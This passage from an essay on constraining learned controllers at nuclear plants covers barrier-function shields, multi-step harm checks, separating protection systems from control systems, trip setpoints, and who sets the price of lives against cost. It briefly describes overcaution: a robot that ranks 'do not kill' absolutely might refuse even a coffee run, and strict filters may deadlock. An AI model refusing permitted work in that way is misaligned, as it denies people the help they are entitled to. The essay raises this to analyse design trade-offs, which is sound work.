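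If a designer puts deaths in the top layer and money below, the plant has the same problem as under strict priority. Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because every car journey has some chance of killing someone. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because it is clear what obeying it involves, and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, a pilot can take over when an airliner's autopilot switches off.

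The same distinction is useful at a reactor. The rule "never block an emergency shutdown" can have absolute priority because the controller can obey it every time, whereas giving "never risk a death" absolute priority would mean never running the plant.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any action that would break a rule. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, survey a mathematical version called a control barrier function. The designer writes a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter permits an action only if

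h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state)

where η is above 0 and at most 1.

Suppose the coolant must stay below 350°C, so h is 350 minus the temperature, and η is 0.2. At 340°C, h is 10 and must be at least 8 after the next step, so the temperature may rise to at most 342°C. After the following step, it may reach at most 343.6°C. The permitted rise shrinks as the temperature approaches the limit, so the temperature never crosses it. If the controller proposes a larger rise, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition.

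The guarantee depends on predicting the next state correctly. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learn the prediction model from data, measure its errors on separate runs, and add a safety margin based on those errors. In tests with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the filtered controller never broke a limit and earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered one. In tests with simulated running robots, the margins were large, and the filter often couldn't find an action that satisfied its condition. It then had to relax the condition, which meant the guarantee no longer held.

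A shield also has to check more than one step ahead. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a small simulated world in which a program must bring people water within two steps of a request. In one situation the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the program spends a step on its own task, it harms nobody at that moment, but it no longer has time to replace the water and deliver it. A check for immediate harm allows this, while a check that calculates the least harm still achievable permits only replacing the water. Similarly, if a reactor's backup pump takes ten minutes to start and the coolant will be too hot in eight, a shield that acts only when the limit is one step away acts too late.

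If every action is harmful, Balogh's rule permits only the least harmful ones. His comparison with penalties supports using a veto. A large enough fixed penalty can have the same effect if the controller's possible gains are bounded, but the veto works however large the gains become. Kushwaha and Biron's review lists two unsolved problems with strict filters. The conditions may be impossible to satisfy, or the filter may cause deadlock, in which the machine is safe but stuck.

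In the plant decision, a ban on actions that add more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident would always shut the plant down, without any coin-flip. A barrier on temperature, however, might miss the danger. If its model assumes that the valves and pipes work, it predicts normal temperatures whether or not the plant keeps running, because the 1 in 10,000 risk comes from failures that the model leaves out. Somebody therefore has to work out which limits on temperature, pressure and power will keep the risk of an accident low enough.

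### A separate protection system

At a nuclear power plant, a protection system enforces those limits by automatically shutting the reactor down if a measurement passes a set value. In the United States, General Design Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems", requires this system to be separate from the ordinary controls. The August 2026 copy of the federal regulations on CustomsMobile, a website about customs and federal rules, still includes it.

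The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists Criterion 24 among its rules for digital instruments and controls. Under this criterion, if any single part of the control system fails, the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The two systems may share some parts, such as a sensor, but the same test applies if a shared part fails or is out of service. A learned controller at a power plant could therefore make bad choices about output without disabling the emergency shutdown. The Oak Ridge supervisory controller relied on this arrangement.

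The requirement isn't universal. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, most research reactors and other facilities that don't produce power can pose an acceptably small risk to the public without this separation. To reach that conclusion, the agency had to judge how much risk is acceptable.

Engineers choose the trip setting, the value that triggers a shutdown, by working backwards from physical damage. Suppose fuel can be damaged above 120% of full power, and in simulations of the worst fault, power climbs another 4 percentage points between the trip signal and the control rods stopping the reaction. The signal must then come by 116%. If the instruments can read up to 5 points too low, the setting has to be 111% or less. American practice usually allows for enough instrument error to give at least a 95% chance that the signal comes in time.

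A setting much closer to 100% would cause needless shutdowns during harmless fluctuations. Nobody enters a value per death when calculating the setting, but the choice still trades money against lives. Suppose lowering the setting to 105% would cause one needless shutdown every two years, at $1 million each, and would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 10 million. The change would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 0.0001 expected deaths a year, or $5 billion per death prevented. An engineer who leaves the setting at 111% has declined to spend that much per death prevented, even if nobody calculated the figure.

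### Who weighs lives against cost

Reactor licences already contain rules for choices like the plant decision. They list the equipment that must be working and how long the reactor may run without it. For example, a plant that loses one of its two emergency cooling systems often has 72 hours to repair it before it must shut down. NRC guidance on changing these time limits generally treats an added chance of core damage below 1 in a million as small, and the added risk in the plant decision is a hundred times that threshold.

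The trade-off between safety and cost therefore happens when regulators and plant owners agree on the 72 hours, when standards committees settle on 95%, and when engineers decide which faults to simulate. A few of these choices involve an explicit price, such as the NRC's price for radiation dose, but most don't, and no document records the dollars per death prevented that each one implies.

American rules allow staff at a nuclear plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if no permitted action would adequately protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves. A person therefore decides what to do when a constrained controller would have no solution, but has very little time to make the hardest decisions.

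Moving the decision to a regulator answers only some versions of the moral objection. A Kantian objects to treating deaths and dollars as interchangeable, and a limit does change how the controller behaves in this respect. If a heatwave raises the cost of the shutdown from $1 million to $3 million, a controller with a penalty of $11.7 million per death would now keep the plant running, while one with a fixed limit on each action would still shut it down. A ban also suits the case of the worker in the building about to fill with steam, since a sensor can detect the worker and waiting costs little. But the regulator who sets the limit has still accepted some risk of death in exchange for affordable electricity. Anyone who thinks all such trades are wrong will object to the regulator's decision as much as to the software's.

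Elizabeth Anderson objected that a price gives the people at risk no say. A public process gives them a say, whether it is used to set a limit or a price. A regulator can publish a draft, hold hearings and defend its decision in court, while a company's programmer does none of this. The NRC published its price per person-rem and answered the public's comments, and a regulator could use the same process to approve a penalty in a reward function.

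Limits have one moral advantage over a price on total deaths, because a regulator can apply them to each person. A cap on every neighbour's risk protects someone who lives next to a plant even when leaving her in danger would be cheaper. But identical limits can cost very different amounts at different plants. If the shadow price is $10 million per death at one plant and $50 million at another, tightening the limit at the first and loosening it at the second could prevent more deaths for the same money.

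The regulator can't see this from the limits alone. A program that uses the Lagrangian method has already calculated λ, so the designer could report it beside the limit in the licence application. The regulator could then compare it with the $9.0 million per death it uses to set its own price for radiation dose, and would have to explain why a limit that costs five times as much should stay.
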